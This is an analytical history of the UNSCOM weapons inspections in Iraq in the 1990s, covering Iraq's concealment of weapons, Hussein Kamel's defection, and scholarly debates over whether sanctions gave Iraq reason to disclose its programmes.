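The original plan lasted less than three months. After inspectors photographed the convoy of enrichment equipment near Fallujah in late June, the committee decided to destroy much of what it had kept. Iraq did this secretly and told UNSCOM only in March 1992. It said it had kept no records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction.

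UNSCOM at first found Iraq's account of the destruction broadly consistent with the evidence. It later concluded that the destruction had helped Iraq conceal weapons, because Iraq could claim to have destroyed anything it wanted to hide. In its October 1995 report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), UNSCOM gave the example of Iraq declaring that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991, when the real number was 83. Iraq had overstated the number by six to hide secret tests and its efforts to build its own missile engines.

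Iraq also planted pieces of ordinary warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed chemical and biological ones, and used this false evidence in its accounts until February 1998. When inspectors found fragments of chemical or biological warheads at an undeclared site, Iraq said a farmer had dug them up, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. It later admitted that the place was another destruction site.

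Some of Iraq's lies are hard to explain. Iraq said it had blown up several missile launchers in July 1991, and it coached witnesses to support that date. UNSCOM marked the claimed sites with crosses on the ground, located them on aerial photographs from that July and saw no sign of destruction. Only then, in August 1997, did Iraq change the date to October 1991. It had kept to the false date for six years and never gave UNSCOM a credible reason. The lie was small and had no obvious purpose, but it probably did Iraq more harm than a larger lie with an innocent motive would have, because inspectors wondered what else had happened between July and October.

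### Who moved it

Some material never reached the demolition sites. In July 1991 Major Izzadin al-Majid of the Special Republican Guard, a force that protected the regime, received orders to hide missile production equipment at his villa in Abu Ghraib. The Guard removed the equipment in March 1992. UNSCOM learned this from Izzadin and other participants, not from the Iraqi government.

Iraq then said that the equipment had come from a convoy of ten vehicles sent to Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit. Aerial photographs from the same period showed more than a hundred vehicles there. Iraq denied that anything else had happened at the site and never explained the other vehicles.

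Iraq moved equipment for making chemical weapons around for longer. It had removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before UNSCOM arrived, and it moved them between sites in Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Iraq claimed that the containers had been at Taji, north of the capital, since 1991. But Butler showed the Council that the factory there had no containers in 1994, and that twenty appeared in mid-1995.

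Hiding all this took engineers, lorries, guards and buyers abroad, so UNSCOM reasoned that several organisations must have taken part. Its picture of them by 1999 was as follows:

| Organisation | Suspected part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Military Industrialization Corporation | Technical advice on what to keep and how to disguise it | Iraq acknowledged its involvement |
| General Intelligence Service (Mukhabarat) | Secret buying through front companies | Its role in importing missile parts in 1995 |
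| Special Republican Guard | Transport and hiding places | Aerial photographs from 1991; Izzadin's testimony |
| Special Security Organization | Direction of the concealment and surveillance of the inspectors | Interviews; informants; convoys that passed checkpoints without papers |

UNSCOM's informants also described a small committee at the top, chaired by Saddam's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud. UNSCOM had photographs and participants' testimony as evidence for the lorries. Its evidence for the chain of command was much weaker because it relied heavily on people it did not name.

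Iraq also had the advantage of watching the inspectors. They were allowed to arrive without notice, but according to the United Nations report, Iraq had apparently learned to predict when and where some inspections would happen. UNSCOM accepted that its own security was partly responsible. During stand-offs in June 1996, a U-2 photographed vehicles moving at Special Security Organization and Special Republican Guard sites. In 1997, teams regularly found missing files, emptied rooms and wiped computers. By then, UNSCOM expected Iraq to block a search rather than let inspectors find anything prohibited.

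### Hussein Kamel

In early August 1995, Iraq still denied having put its biological agents in weapons, and it was threatening to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. Aziz repeated the threat to Ekéus in Baghdad on 5 August. Two days later Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left for Jordan, which gave him asylum.

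Iraq reversed its position within a week. On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the Military Industrialization Corporation, invited Ekéus back to Baghdad. He wrote that Kamel had hidden important information and ordered technical staff not to reveal it, even to Aziz. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline. When Ekéus arrived on 17 August, Iraq told him that it had filled 166 bombs (a figure it later revised to 157) and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. Over the next two days it also admitted making and testing engines for Scud-type missiles.

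On 20 August Ekéus complained publicly that he still had not received any documents. Shortly afterwards, as his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Amer Rashid asked him to stop at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some prohibited missile components. The boxes held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme.

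UNSCOM called the discovery one of its most significant breakthroughs in four years, but the material was obviously incomplete. It lacked the archives of the defence ministry and the corporation's headquarters. Butler later added that it contained no instructions for making chemical agents and none of the drawings Iraq would need to assemble a complete Scud.

UNSCOM didn't believe the documents had been Kamel's private hoard. A photograph from 26 July showed about ten containers at the farm. Iraq said they were for the annual potato harvest, but photographs from other years showed none. On 9 August, the day after Kamel reached Jordan, the containers were gone, lorries were coming and going, and crates stood near the chicken house. The farm's manager said Special Security officers had detained him that day. Butler suspected the officers had gathered papers from several hiding places, sorted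 them and left UNSCOM the ones they could spare, though he admitted he lacked strong evidence.

The papers contradicted Iraq's claim that Kamel had acted alone. In one of them, the Al-Atheer document, the orders to conceal came from a committee.

Kamel gave his own version in Amman on 22 August, in a meeting of about three hours with Ekéus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, which Smidovich wrote, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq had kept missile blueprints and moulds, and nuclear designs on microfiche. He also said the Special Guards were hiding two Russian-made launchers, one of them in pieces, which he described as a first step towards resuming production. He dismissed the story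 about documents at his farm as a joke.

Kamel's testimony therefore supported both sides of the argument. He confirmed that the state had organised the concealment and was preserving the means to start again, but he said the weapons were gone. He also told the inspectors not to underestimate their effect, because Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after their visits began.

UNSCOM had reasons not to take Hussein Kamel at his word. He denied the crash nuclear programme of 1990, although the Iraqi government had just admitted it. He also thought Iraq had flight-tested chemical warheads once at most, but Iraq disclosed three tests a few weeks later. Even so, he had run the programmes and wanted to bring down the government he had fled, so it is difficult to see why he would have protected any hidden stocks he knew about.

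### Why UNSCOM withdrew its earlier findings

The disclosures that followed Kamel's departure forced UNSCOM to revise its favourable report of June 1995 on missiles and chemical weapons.

Inspectors can check a claim carefully and still end up supporting a false account, as they did with VX. Iraq had said that its VX work failed, and in the spring of 1995 it told UNSCOM where it had buried one of the main ingredients. According to the United Nations report of that June, inspectors sampled the site and found the pure chemical in pits roughly the right size for the declared quantity. But the pits could not show how much VX Iraq had made from its other supplies. Iraq had declared 260 kilograms of VX, all from 1988. In November it raised the figure to 1.8 tonnes for 1988 and added another 1.5 tonnes for 1990.

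UNSCOM later said that its favourable conclusions had generally rested on "accepting Iraq's declarations at face value". After August 1995 it asked for documents or physical evidence, began to investigate Iraq's concealment, and re-examined the secret destruction of 1991. This made UNSCOM harder to deceive, but it also left Iraq with far more to prove.

### Gyroscopes in the Tigris

UNSCOM soon had new reasons for suspicion. Missiles use gyroscopes to stay on course, and Ekéus told the Middle East Quarterly that gyroscopes were a bottleneck in Iraq's production of longer-range missiles. In October 1995 Iraq handed over 18 gyroscopic instruments for prohibited missiles but did not satisfactorily explain why it had kept them. It also admitted that in late 1993 it had ordered one of its plants to start work on such instruments.

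Jordan then intercepted a large shipment of missile components on its way to Iraq, as UNSCOM reported in December in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq denied trying to buy the components but acknowledged that some were already in the country. On 9 December divers hired by UNSCOM brought up six missile instruments from the bottom of the Tigris near Baghdad, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq*. Ekéus later showed the Security Council a muddy gyroscope from the search.

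The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, traced the gyroscopes to Russia, where they had reportedly been taken from submarine missiles being dismantled under the START I arms control treaty. According to press reports, 115 were seized in Jordan, but researchers at Moscow's PIR Center believed the whole deal covered more than 800. Iraq had received a sample of ten and thrown them into the river to avoid detection.

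Aziz had promised full openness in August, so the timing was terrible for Iraq. But the deal dated from 1994, and may have been a leftover that officials were too frightened to declare rather than a new decision to cheat. The episode also supports Cleminson's point about trade controls, since Iraq needed foreign parts and a neighbour stopped the main shipment.

Two earlier projects are harder to reconcile with the view that monitoring kept Iraq disarmed. In 1993 and 1994 Iraq secretly test-flew anti-aircraft missiles converted to hit ground targets. It also tried to copy Scud gyroscopes, using staff and workshops that UNSCOM was monitoring. Part of this work came before UNSCOM's full missile monitoring began in August 1994, but it still shows that Iraq was willing to attempt such projects despite the inspectors' presence.

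### From past deception to present possession

By 1996 UNSCOM held that it could not assume Iraq had stopped hiding weapons. Its reasoning was roughly that Iraq had run a concealment system for four years without UNSCOM understanding its extent, and that Iraq said it had shut the system down in 1995 but had offered no proof and kept changing its accounts.

Iraq attacked this reasoning before the Security Council on 2 June 1998. In *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi (1998) complained that UNSCOM now based everything it did on the "theory of concealment" and gave no weight to the weapons already destroyed or to the failure to find any more. UNSCOM had suspected Iraq of hiding up to 25 working missiles. It had sent IAEA inspectors to look for nuclear material on farms, in a church and in a monastery, and had taken samples at the presidential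 sites. The Iraqi officials said all these searches had found nothing.

Iraq also objected that UNSCOM would not give it a final list of questions. UNSCOM had refused in April 1998, saying that Iraq might then answer only those questions and keep quiet about everything else. Iraq argued that it could never finish on those terms, and quoted UNSCOM's own admission in June 1995 that accounting for every item was "beyond the realm of possibility" after the wars and the secret destruction.

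UNSCOM's finds seriously weakened Iraq's case. Its divers had pulled missile parts out of the Tigris, and its inspectors had recovered mustard shells, yet Al-Qaysi told the Council that hundreds of inspections since the end of 1991 had not found a single prohibited weapon or component.

Butler briefed the Council the next day, at a meeting that was already scheduled. He showed aerial photographs that contradicted Iraq's dates for the secret destruction, and asked the Council whether UNSCOM should accept declarations it knew to be wrong. He did not answer Iraq point by point. The part of the briefing in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) describes the searches as "inconclusive", but UNSCOM thought they had added circumstantial evidence that the concealment system still existed.

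Reasonable people could disagree about what an empty building showed, because that depends on how likely the search was to find hidden weapons. Suppose each search has a one in ten chance of catching a state that is hiding weapons. If twenty independent searches find nothing, the odds that the state is hiding any fall to about an eighth of what they were. If advance warning cuts the chance to one in a hundred, the same twenty searches reduce the odds by less than a fifth. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. Iraq was in effect counting the searches, while UNSCOM was asking how good each one had been. UNSCOM had solid evidence that Iraq tracked its teams and moved things before they arrived, so it was right to give the empty searches little weight.

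A search that finds nothing can't raise the odds that weapons are hidden. An emptied room shows that somebody removed something, but it might have been a file about Saddam's bodyguards. UNSCOM itself called some of the friction understandable, given how sensitive these sites were. To conclude from Iraq's continuing concealment that it still had weapons, UNSCOM needed evidence of what Iraq was concealing.

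In July 1998, an UNSCOM inspector at Iraqi air force headquarters found a record of chemical munitions used in the 1980s. It indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and refused to return it. This was good evidence that Iraq was still withholding relevant papers and that UNSCOM's starting figures were wrong, but the document could not show whether any of the 6,000 bombs still existed.

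In June 1998 UNSCOM said what would change its mind: the 1991 orders to mislead inspectors, the minutes of the high-level committee, the orders for the secret destruction and Iraq's own investigation of the chicken farm. These would have been strong evidence, and a state that had stopped hiding weapons would have had good reason to hand them over. Iraq said that they did not exist. It had said the same thing before August 1995, so UNSCOM's disbelief was reasonable. But if Iraq was now telling the truth, it could not meet the request. Partial cooperation did not help it much, because each newly found document also proved that the previous denial had been false. Butler told the Council that Iraq still had documents and that the remaining question was how many.

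Inspections could therefore refute the suspicion only in part. UNSCOM could test a claim about 25 missiles against the number Iraq had imported, and it eventually accounted for all but two of the imported missiles. It had no comparable way to test the broader claim that Iraq was hiding something somewhere. Although searchers found no hidden stockpiles after 2003, UNSCOM was justified in 1998 in refusing to certify that Iraq had disarmed. Those who said that Iraq definitely still had weapons claimed more than the evidence of concealment could support, and they had to discount Kamel, the best-placed witness UNSCOM ever interviewed.

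## The view that Iraq was given no reason to comply

Some analysts blame the failure in Iraq on incentives rather than access, because inspectors do not need to find hidden weapons if the government that hid them is willing to disclose them. Pauly makes this case most fully in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He argues that Saddam Hussein took the threats against him seriously and made major concessions to get the sanctions lifted, but stopped cooperating once he decided that no concession would be enough.

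Iraqi officials said much the same at the time, and Rolf Ekéus later partly agreed. Pauly quotes him as saying that UNSCOM's biggest problem was "selling cooperation to the Iraqis", because American leaders could not, for political reasons, lift sanctions even if Iraq disarmed.

### The dispute over paragraph 22

Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. By 1994, France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions gradually to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete, verified disarmament first.

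The wording of the clause favours the American and British position. It requires Iraq to have completed "all actions" in the disarmament paragraphs, and then ends the whole export ban at once. There was also a practical argument for caution, since restoring the ban if Iraq later cheated would take a new resolution, which France, Russia or China could veto. But the all-or-nothing rule meant that Iraq could hand over most of its weapons and still be unable to sell its oil. It never received partial relief that might have convinced it that full relief would follow.

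American officials also demanded more than disarmament. They often said that Iraq must comply with all relevant resolutions, including those on missing Kuwaitis and stolen property. The UN Security Council did use the phrase "all relevant resolutions" in Resolution 687, but in paragraph 21, which deals with sales *to* Iraq. Paragraph 22 mentions only the disarmament paragraphs. (Paragraph 28 helps the American reading a little, since it provides for regular reviews of the export ban in the light of Iraq's compliance with the whole resolution.)

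Iraq had the stronger case in this legal argument, but it could not enforce its reading because the United States could block the Council's agreement for any reason.

### What American officials said

On 20 May 1991, six weeks after Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms, a reporter asked President George H. W. Bush whether sanctions would last as long as Saddam did. According to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1991), Bush first said that the United States would lift them if Iraq complied with "every provision" of the UN resolutions. When pressed, he said he did not want to lift them "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power". Secretary of State James Baker repeated this position to Congress two days later. Fletcher and Theodoulou's *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (1991) noted that his statement went further than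 the ceasefire resolution. In the oil trade press, MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) attributed the same position to Britain.

Bill Clinton's administration also sent mixed signals. *Iraq Sanctions*, a list of American statements from the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, records that a week before taking office in January 1993, Clinton said Saddam need only "change his behavior". The next day he denied that his policy differed from Bush's.

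*Policy Speech on Iraq* (Albright, 1997), given by US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright at Georgetown University on 26 March 1997, is the best-known statement. Albright said the United States did "not agree with the nations who argue" that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every Security Council resolution. She also said there was overwhelming evidence that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful", and offered to open a dialogue with "the successor regime".

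Pauly writes that Albright called for a change of government, but Albright said only that such a change "could lead to a change in U.S. policy". The distinction cannot have mattered much to the Iraqi government, since she had set a condition for Saddam and said in advance that he would not meet it.

Iraq replied the next day with its *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Government of Iraq, 1997). Iraq's ambassador, Nizar Hamdoon, quoted paragraph 22 against her and told the Council that she had admitted a covert plan to use Chapter VII to "settle accounts with Iraq".

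In November 1997, after Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American staff, Clinton said Iraq had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam Hussein] lasts". Reporters asked Clinton's spokesman that day whether the end of Saddam's rule was now a condition for lifting sanctions. McCurry (1997), in *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry*, replied that the Security Council had never listed it as one and that the United States wanted "simple compliance". He also called the conditions for lifting sanctions "a moot point when it comes to Saddam Hussein".

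The US position on sanctions was clearer by early 1998. When Kofi Annan negotiated access to the presidential sites that February, the Clinton administration said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. A State Department spokesman said the end of sanctions was "a long way off".

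The U.S. Congress' *Iraq Liberation Act of 1998* (1998) then declared that it "should be the policy of the United States" to support efforts to remove Saddam's regime. It authorised up to $97 million in military aid to opposition groups but gave the president no new authority to use American forces. In *Statement on Signing the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) looked forward to "new leadership in Iraq" and promised to keep supporting the Council's disarmament work.

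Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August 1998, two months before Congress passed the Act, and halted UNSCOM's remaining work on 31 October, the day Clinton signed it. The Act may have affected the October decision, but the earlier statements, which had accumulated over seven years, matter more in explaining the August one.

### Why Iraq might stay silent

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that further denial kept the sanctions in place, but further admissions also made relief less likely. Because Iraq had already lied, each admission exposed an earlier lie and made people wonder what else it was hiding.

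The historian Gudrun Harrer, quoted in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make light, strong tubes for uranium centrifuges. Iraq had not declared the machine, and the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. Declaring it would only have led them to ask what other equipment Iraq had not declared. An honest official could have concluded that silence was safer, even if nobody planned to use the machine.

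Pauly starts from the coercer's side, with what he calls the assurance dilemma. Anyone who threatens a state to make it disarm is also promising to stop if it complies, and the target has to believe both the threat and the promise. A powerful coercer can easily make its threats believable, but its power can make the promise less believable, since nothing prevents it from continuing the punishment after the target concedes.

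Braut-Hegghammer and Pauly agree about much of the history but differ over where the main obstacle lay. Braut-Hegghammer emphasises disorder inside the Iraqi state. She describes principal-agent problems, in which a leader depends on subordinates who have their own interests and know things he does not. Iraqi officials feared that even disclosures Saddam had authorised might enrage him. Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the coercers never made a believable offer and did not recognise transparency when they got it.

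If Pauly is right, a firm promise of sanctions relief could have produced a full account, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, the promise would also have had to reach engineers and guards who were hiding papers at home and feared prison more than sanctions. Her explanation seems to fit Iraq's six-year defence of a pointless false date for destroying its missile launchers better, while Pauly's seems to better fit the May 1995 debate over biological weapons, which is preserved in the recordings described below.

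### A worked example

A simple calculation illustrates the assurance dilemma. Let *p* be the chance that disclosure brings relief, *V* the value of that relief to the state, and *C* the harm disclosure does to the state by raising new suspicion, adding years of questions or giving bombers a list of targets, for example. The state discloses only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*. The numbers here are illustrative, in arbitrary units.

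| Situation | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* | *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief is fairly likely | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 20 | Disclose |
| Relief is unlikely | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Hide |
| Relief is unlikely, but sanctions hurt twice as much | 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 20 | Break even |
| Relief is unlikely, but the secret is already out | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | Disclose |
| Relief is impossible | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 | Hide |

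If relief is worth 100 to the state and talking does it 20 in harm, the state stops talking when the chance of relief falls below one in five, even though it wants relief and fears its enemies as much as before. Harsher sanctions can make up for a low chance of relief, but not for a chance of zero. Pauly uses this logic to argue against the common view that Iraq defied the Council because the sanctions were too easy to evade or the threats too weak.

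The value of disclosure depends on how much it *improves* the chance of relief, which the example leaves out and which mattered in 1991. Suppose Iraq thought it had a 50 per cent chance of relief if it hid everything and 60 per cent if it confessed. Confession would then be worth only 10 units, and Iraq would hide its programmes even though it was optimistic about relief. Pauly's evidence suggests that this was roughly Iraq's position after the war, when its leaders expected the inspections to be short. A government may therefore lie because it thinks the lie will work, and the coercer is at fault only when the government lies because it has given up hope of relief.

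### The recordings of Saddam's meetings

Saddam routinely recorded his meetings with ministers and advisers. American-led forces captured many of these recordings in 2003, along with other Iraqi records, and shipped them to the United States. Researchers could then compare what Iraqi leaders said in private with what they told inspectors.

In August 1991, Saddam was already telling his advisers it was a mistake to think you could reduce the harm an enemy had decided to do you. "I have given them everything," he said, listing missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He complained that Iraq had received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

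The recording is good evidence that Saddam felt cheated, but he had not yet given the Council a fair chance to keep its side of the bargain. He had been waiting only four months. More important, Iraq was hiding much of what it had given up, and the Council could hardly reward concessions that were kept secret from it.

Iraq made a more visible concession in November 1993, when it accepted long-term monitoring. The CIA later judged that Iraq had hoped this would end the sanctions immediately. After another disappointing UNSCOM report in September 1994, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, telling his advisers that mobilisation had to continue because the sanctions were still in place.

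By early 1995 Saddam was losing patience with the inspectors' questions. When Tariq Aziz told him that Ekéus was asking again about purchases for the missile programme, Saddam objected that if UNSCOM closed a file and then went looking for the key, "it was not closed". He worried that the questions about biology were "nothing but excuses". Aziz thought Iraq could settle the missile issue, but he predicted that once the technical and legal excuses were gone, the Americans would refuse for political reasons.

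The May 1995 meeting is the most informative because the participants were deciding what to admit. Aziz recommended admitting that Iraq had once had a biological weapons programme. He said UNSCOM's latest report had frustrated France and Russia because it showed "a large gap they could not fight". If Iraq closed the gap, the two governments could put forward their plans for sanctions relief. Aziz doubted that anything would satisfy Washington, but he thought a confession might win over other Council members.

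Hussein Kamel, who defected three months later, was more cautious. He asked whether it was better to announce the programme or "stay secretive", and mentioned an undeclared nuclear problem that he thought the inspectors already knew about. He advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Instead, he wanted specialists to work out how Iraq could settle the question of the "17 tons", evidently the missing growth media.

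Iraq's admission of 1 July followed this advice almost exactly. The sequence supports Pauly's view that the prospect of sanctions relief could move Iraq towards disclosure. But the admission was only partial, and Iraq withheld what it thought UNSCOM could not prove.

Iraq's leaders sounded much less hopeful after Kamel's defection and the disclosures that followed. In meetings between November 1995 and January 1996, Vice President Taha Ma'ruf said that paragraph 22 had become a political issue and was no longer "a technical or legal issue". Another vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, thought the coming American election ruled out any relief. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

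At a meeting that Pauly dates to a week before the final break in 1998, Saddam said that Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of the resolutions in three years and might spend another ten years on the remaining 5 per cent. He also told his colleagues he feared they might think Iraq still had hidden weapons, and assured them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." If he thought even they might doubt him, he could not reasonably expect UNSCOM to take his word for it.

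The recordings are limited evidence. Researchers can study only the meetings Saddam taped, and only if the tapes survived the war and American officials translated and released them. Some speakers are unidentified and some words are inaudible. People were also speaking in front of a ruler who could have them killed, so they had good reason to echo his grievances. Saddam may also have been performing for them.

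Pauly reports finding no new evidence for the popular theory that Saddam kept up doubts about his weapons to frighten Iran or Israel, but the recordings would not show such a bluff if he kept it to himself. The recorded complaints about sanctions are more reliable evidence, because they recur over several years, come from several people and fit what Iraq was doing at the time.

### Admitting what others already knew

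Pauly tests his argument by asking when Iraq made admissions. If Iraq hid things because disclosure would give its enemies new grounds for punishment, it should have talked more freely about whatever it believed they had already discovered, since admitting those things would add little risk.

He finds this pattern from the start. In spring 1991 Kamel told Jafar Dhia Jafar, who was preparing the nuclear declaration, to write only about "the activities that are known already". Later that year Iraq admitted its plans for a centrifuge plant at Al-Furat when inspectors presented evidence, according to Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme. Meanwhile Obeidi was hiding the programme's laboratory at Rashdiya, which inspectors had not identified. His staff stripped the building to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without traces of enriched uranium.

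Kamel's defection in August 1995 is the best test of this view, because it suddenly changed what Iraq believed others knew, while the Council had made no new offer. Within a week Husam Amin, the official who dealt with the inspectors, had written a report on which programmes Kamel knew about and which of those Iraq had declared. Iraq then disclosed far more than it had in years of ordinary questioning.

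Kamel denied the crash nuclear programme after Iraq had admitted it, although Pauly says Kamel told UNSCOM about it. The actual sequence helps Pauly's argument, because it shows that Iraq was responding to what it feared Kamel would say.

The test has two weaknesses. The first is that researchers can seldom observe what Iraq thought others knew, and if they infer it from what Iraq admitted, the argument becomes circular. The May 1995 recording and Amin's report avoid this problem because both show officials discussing the question directly. The second weakness is harder to overcome. Any guilty party tends to confess only to what others can prove, whatever it expects in return. A government protecting a secret arsenal would have behaved the same way, and for several years UNSCOM could not tell the difference.

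Pauly argues that his theory applies best to the years between 1993 and 1998. He accepts that Saddam initially wanted to keep the option of restarting his programmes, and that the theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002.

### Iraq's lies and the refusal of oil-for-food

American officials replied that Iraq had never done what would have earned it relief. Albright said at Georgetown that if Iraq had complied early, the oil trade would have resumed and its economy would have recovered, but that its leaders had instead "lied".

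The chronology supports her view of 1991. Iraq denied its biological programme on 18 April, a month before Bush answered the reporter, so his remarks cannot have caused that lie, though they may have given Iraq a reason to persist with it. Braut-Hegghammer and Riste (2005) likewise conclude in *Were WMDs the Real Issue* that Iraq's compliance was far from complete "from the outset".

The oil-for-food offers also count against this view. Iraq rejected the Council's early offer of limited oil sales. In April 1995, under pressure from China, France and Russia to relieve the suffering caused by sanctions, the Council offered to let Iraq sell $1 billion of oil every ninety days to buy food and medicine. Saddam refused this as well, and in July he threatened to end cooperation unless the Council lifted the sanctions entirely, but he gave way in November 1995.

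These refusals undermine Iraq's claim that the Council alone was responsible for its people's hardship, because for years Saddam turned down money for food while he held out for control of all the oil revenue. The refusals are weaker evidence on whether disarmament would have brought relief, since oil-for-food was never a reward for disarming. Albright said it was "not related to the larger question" of lifting sanctions. In the terms of the worked example, the program made sanctions less painful without raising the chance that disclosure would end them.

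Iraq also complained about how the programme worked. The Government of Iraq said that by 21 March 1997 the UN sanctions committee had approved only 62 of the 359 contracts for food and medicine it had received. Another 20 were on hold, all because of the United States, which said the committee had to check each contract for goods that Iraq could use in weapons. In February 1998, the Clinton administration backed a plan to more than double the amount of oil Iraq could sell (Clinton 1998, *Videotaped Remarks on Expansion of United Nations Security Council Resolution 986*).

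Other Security Council members also supported keeping sanctions in place. In a letter to Congress in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), Clinton said that no Council member had questioned the need to continue them in that year's debate on Iraqi obstruction. After Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998, the Council voted unanimously to stop reviewing the sanctions until Iraq resumed cooperation. Clinton welcomed the vote in *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Vote on Iraq* (1998). Iraq's obstruction made it harder for France and Russia to help Iraq, as Aziz had recognised in May 1995.

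Still, the reply does not show that the United States would have lifted sanctions if Iraq had complied. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official whom Pauly quotes, recalled that a hostile Congress "would have leapt down our throats" if the administration had loosened them drastically. UNSCOM never reported full compliance, so the United States never had to decide whether to veto sanctions relief that Iraq had earned.

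Even a government that expected no relief had something to gain from keeping inspectors. Menton (2024), in *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq's Escalation Playbook in the 1990s*, calls Saddam's decision to undermine them "a crucial blunder". Saddam assumed that the United States knew he no longer had a nuclear programme, so he took its accusations as a pretext for removing him. But without inspectors he had no trusted witness to contradict those accusations. He saw a choice between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and overlooked the risk that sending the inspectors away would make a war easier to justify.

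## The view that inspection served the aims of its strongest backers

Iraq also objected to the inspectors themselves, whom it accused of working for the United States. Its ambassador made the charge in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998), four days after Scott Ritter resigned from UNSCOM. The ambassador wrote that the resignation had confirmed that the United States controlled the commission, including its schedule.

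The charge gained ground in January 1999, when American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces. Another Iraqi ambassador, Salah al-Mokhtar, said in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* that the reports proved "Iraq's grievances were justified". Vest and Madsen (1999) argued in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* that American eavesdropping had undone UNSCOM. By late March, Russia was calling for the Council to abolish UNSCOM, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Ritter said in Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that UNSCOM had become "a United States operation, not a United Nations operation".

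UNSCOM's authority depended on whether it worked for the whole Security Council. Braut-Hegghammer and Riste describe an arrangement in which inspectors were responsible for the technical account of Iraq's weapons and the Council decided whether Iraq was a threat. Russia and China had little reason to accept that account if UNSCOM served only some members. If one member was using the inspections to collect intelligence for itself, the others could question UNSCOM's reasons for choosing a site even when its findings there were correct.

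### Why UNSCOM needed foreign intelligence

UNSCOM had to find things that Iraq had hidden, but the UN employed no specialists in that work. Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to help set up the Information Assessment Unit. He said in a Frontline interview, *What UNSCOM Achieved*, that the UN had no photographic interpretation centre. The people who interpret U-2 photographs work for governments, mostly in intelligence agencies, so UNSCOM borrowed them.

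Ekéus explained the U-2 flights in the Yale-UN Oral History (2000). An American pilot flew the aircraft, formally under UNSCOM's command. UNSCOM gave Iraq about two days' notice, a 14-hour window, and the aircraft's entry point and exit time, but not its route. Analysts then looked for oddities such as new ventilation on a factory roof or heavy traffic to a remote place, and sent helicopters to look closer. Ekéus estimated that nine out of ten cases turned out to be innocent. If Iraq refused to acknowledge a flight, the United States would not let the aircraft go without fighter cover, so UNSCOM had to choose between cancelling the flight and accepting a large American military operation over Iraq.

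Suppliers' records, such as those for growth media, showed UNSCOM what Iraq had bought, and Israel helped it interpret U-2 photographs. Ritter says he asked American officials for a couple of weeks with their photo interpreters, and they replied that it would take too many people. Ekéus then let him take the film to Israel, with written American approval for each request, and the cooperation began in July 1995. Barton Gellman of the Washington Post told Frontline that the Israelis could often tell UNSCOM who worked in a building or what cargo had gone in. Ritter thought that without the Israelis, UNSCOM would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995.

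All this information was supposed to go only to UNSCOM. Ekéus told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that inspectors signed a contract never to reveal their findings to their governments or the public. Richard Butler described a weaker promise in Frontline's interview *Richard Butler*. Staff agreed not to pass information to unauthorised people while they worked for UNSCOM, and he took it for granted that they briefed their governments when they went home.

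Information had always passed in both directions between UNSCOM and the governments that supported it. The United States controlled access to the U-2 film, and Israel saw American pictures of Iraq in return for its help. Ekéus knew about both arrangements and accepted them.

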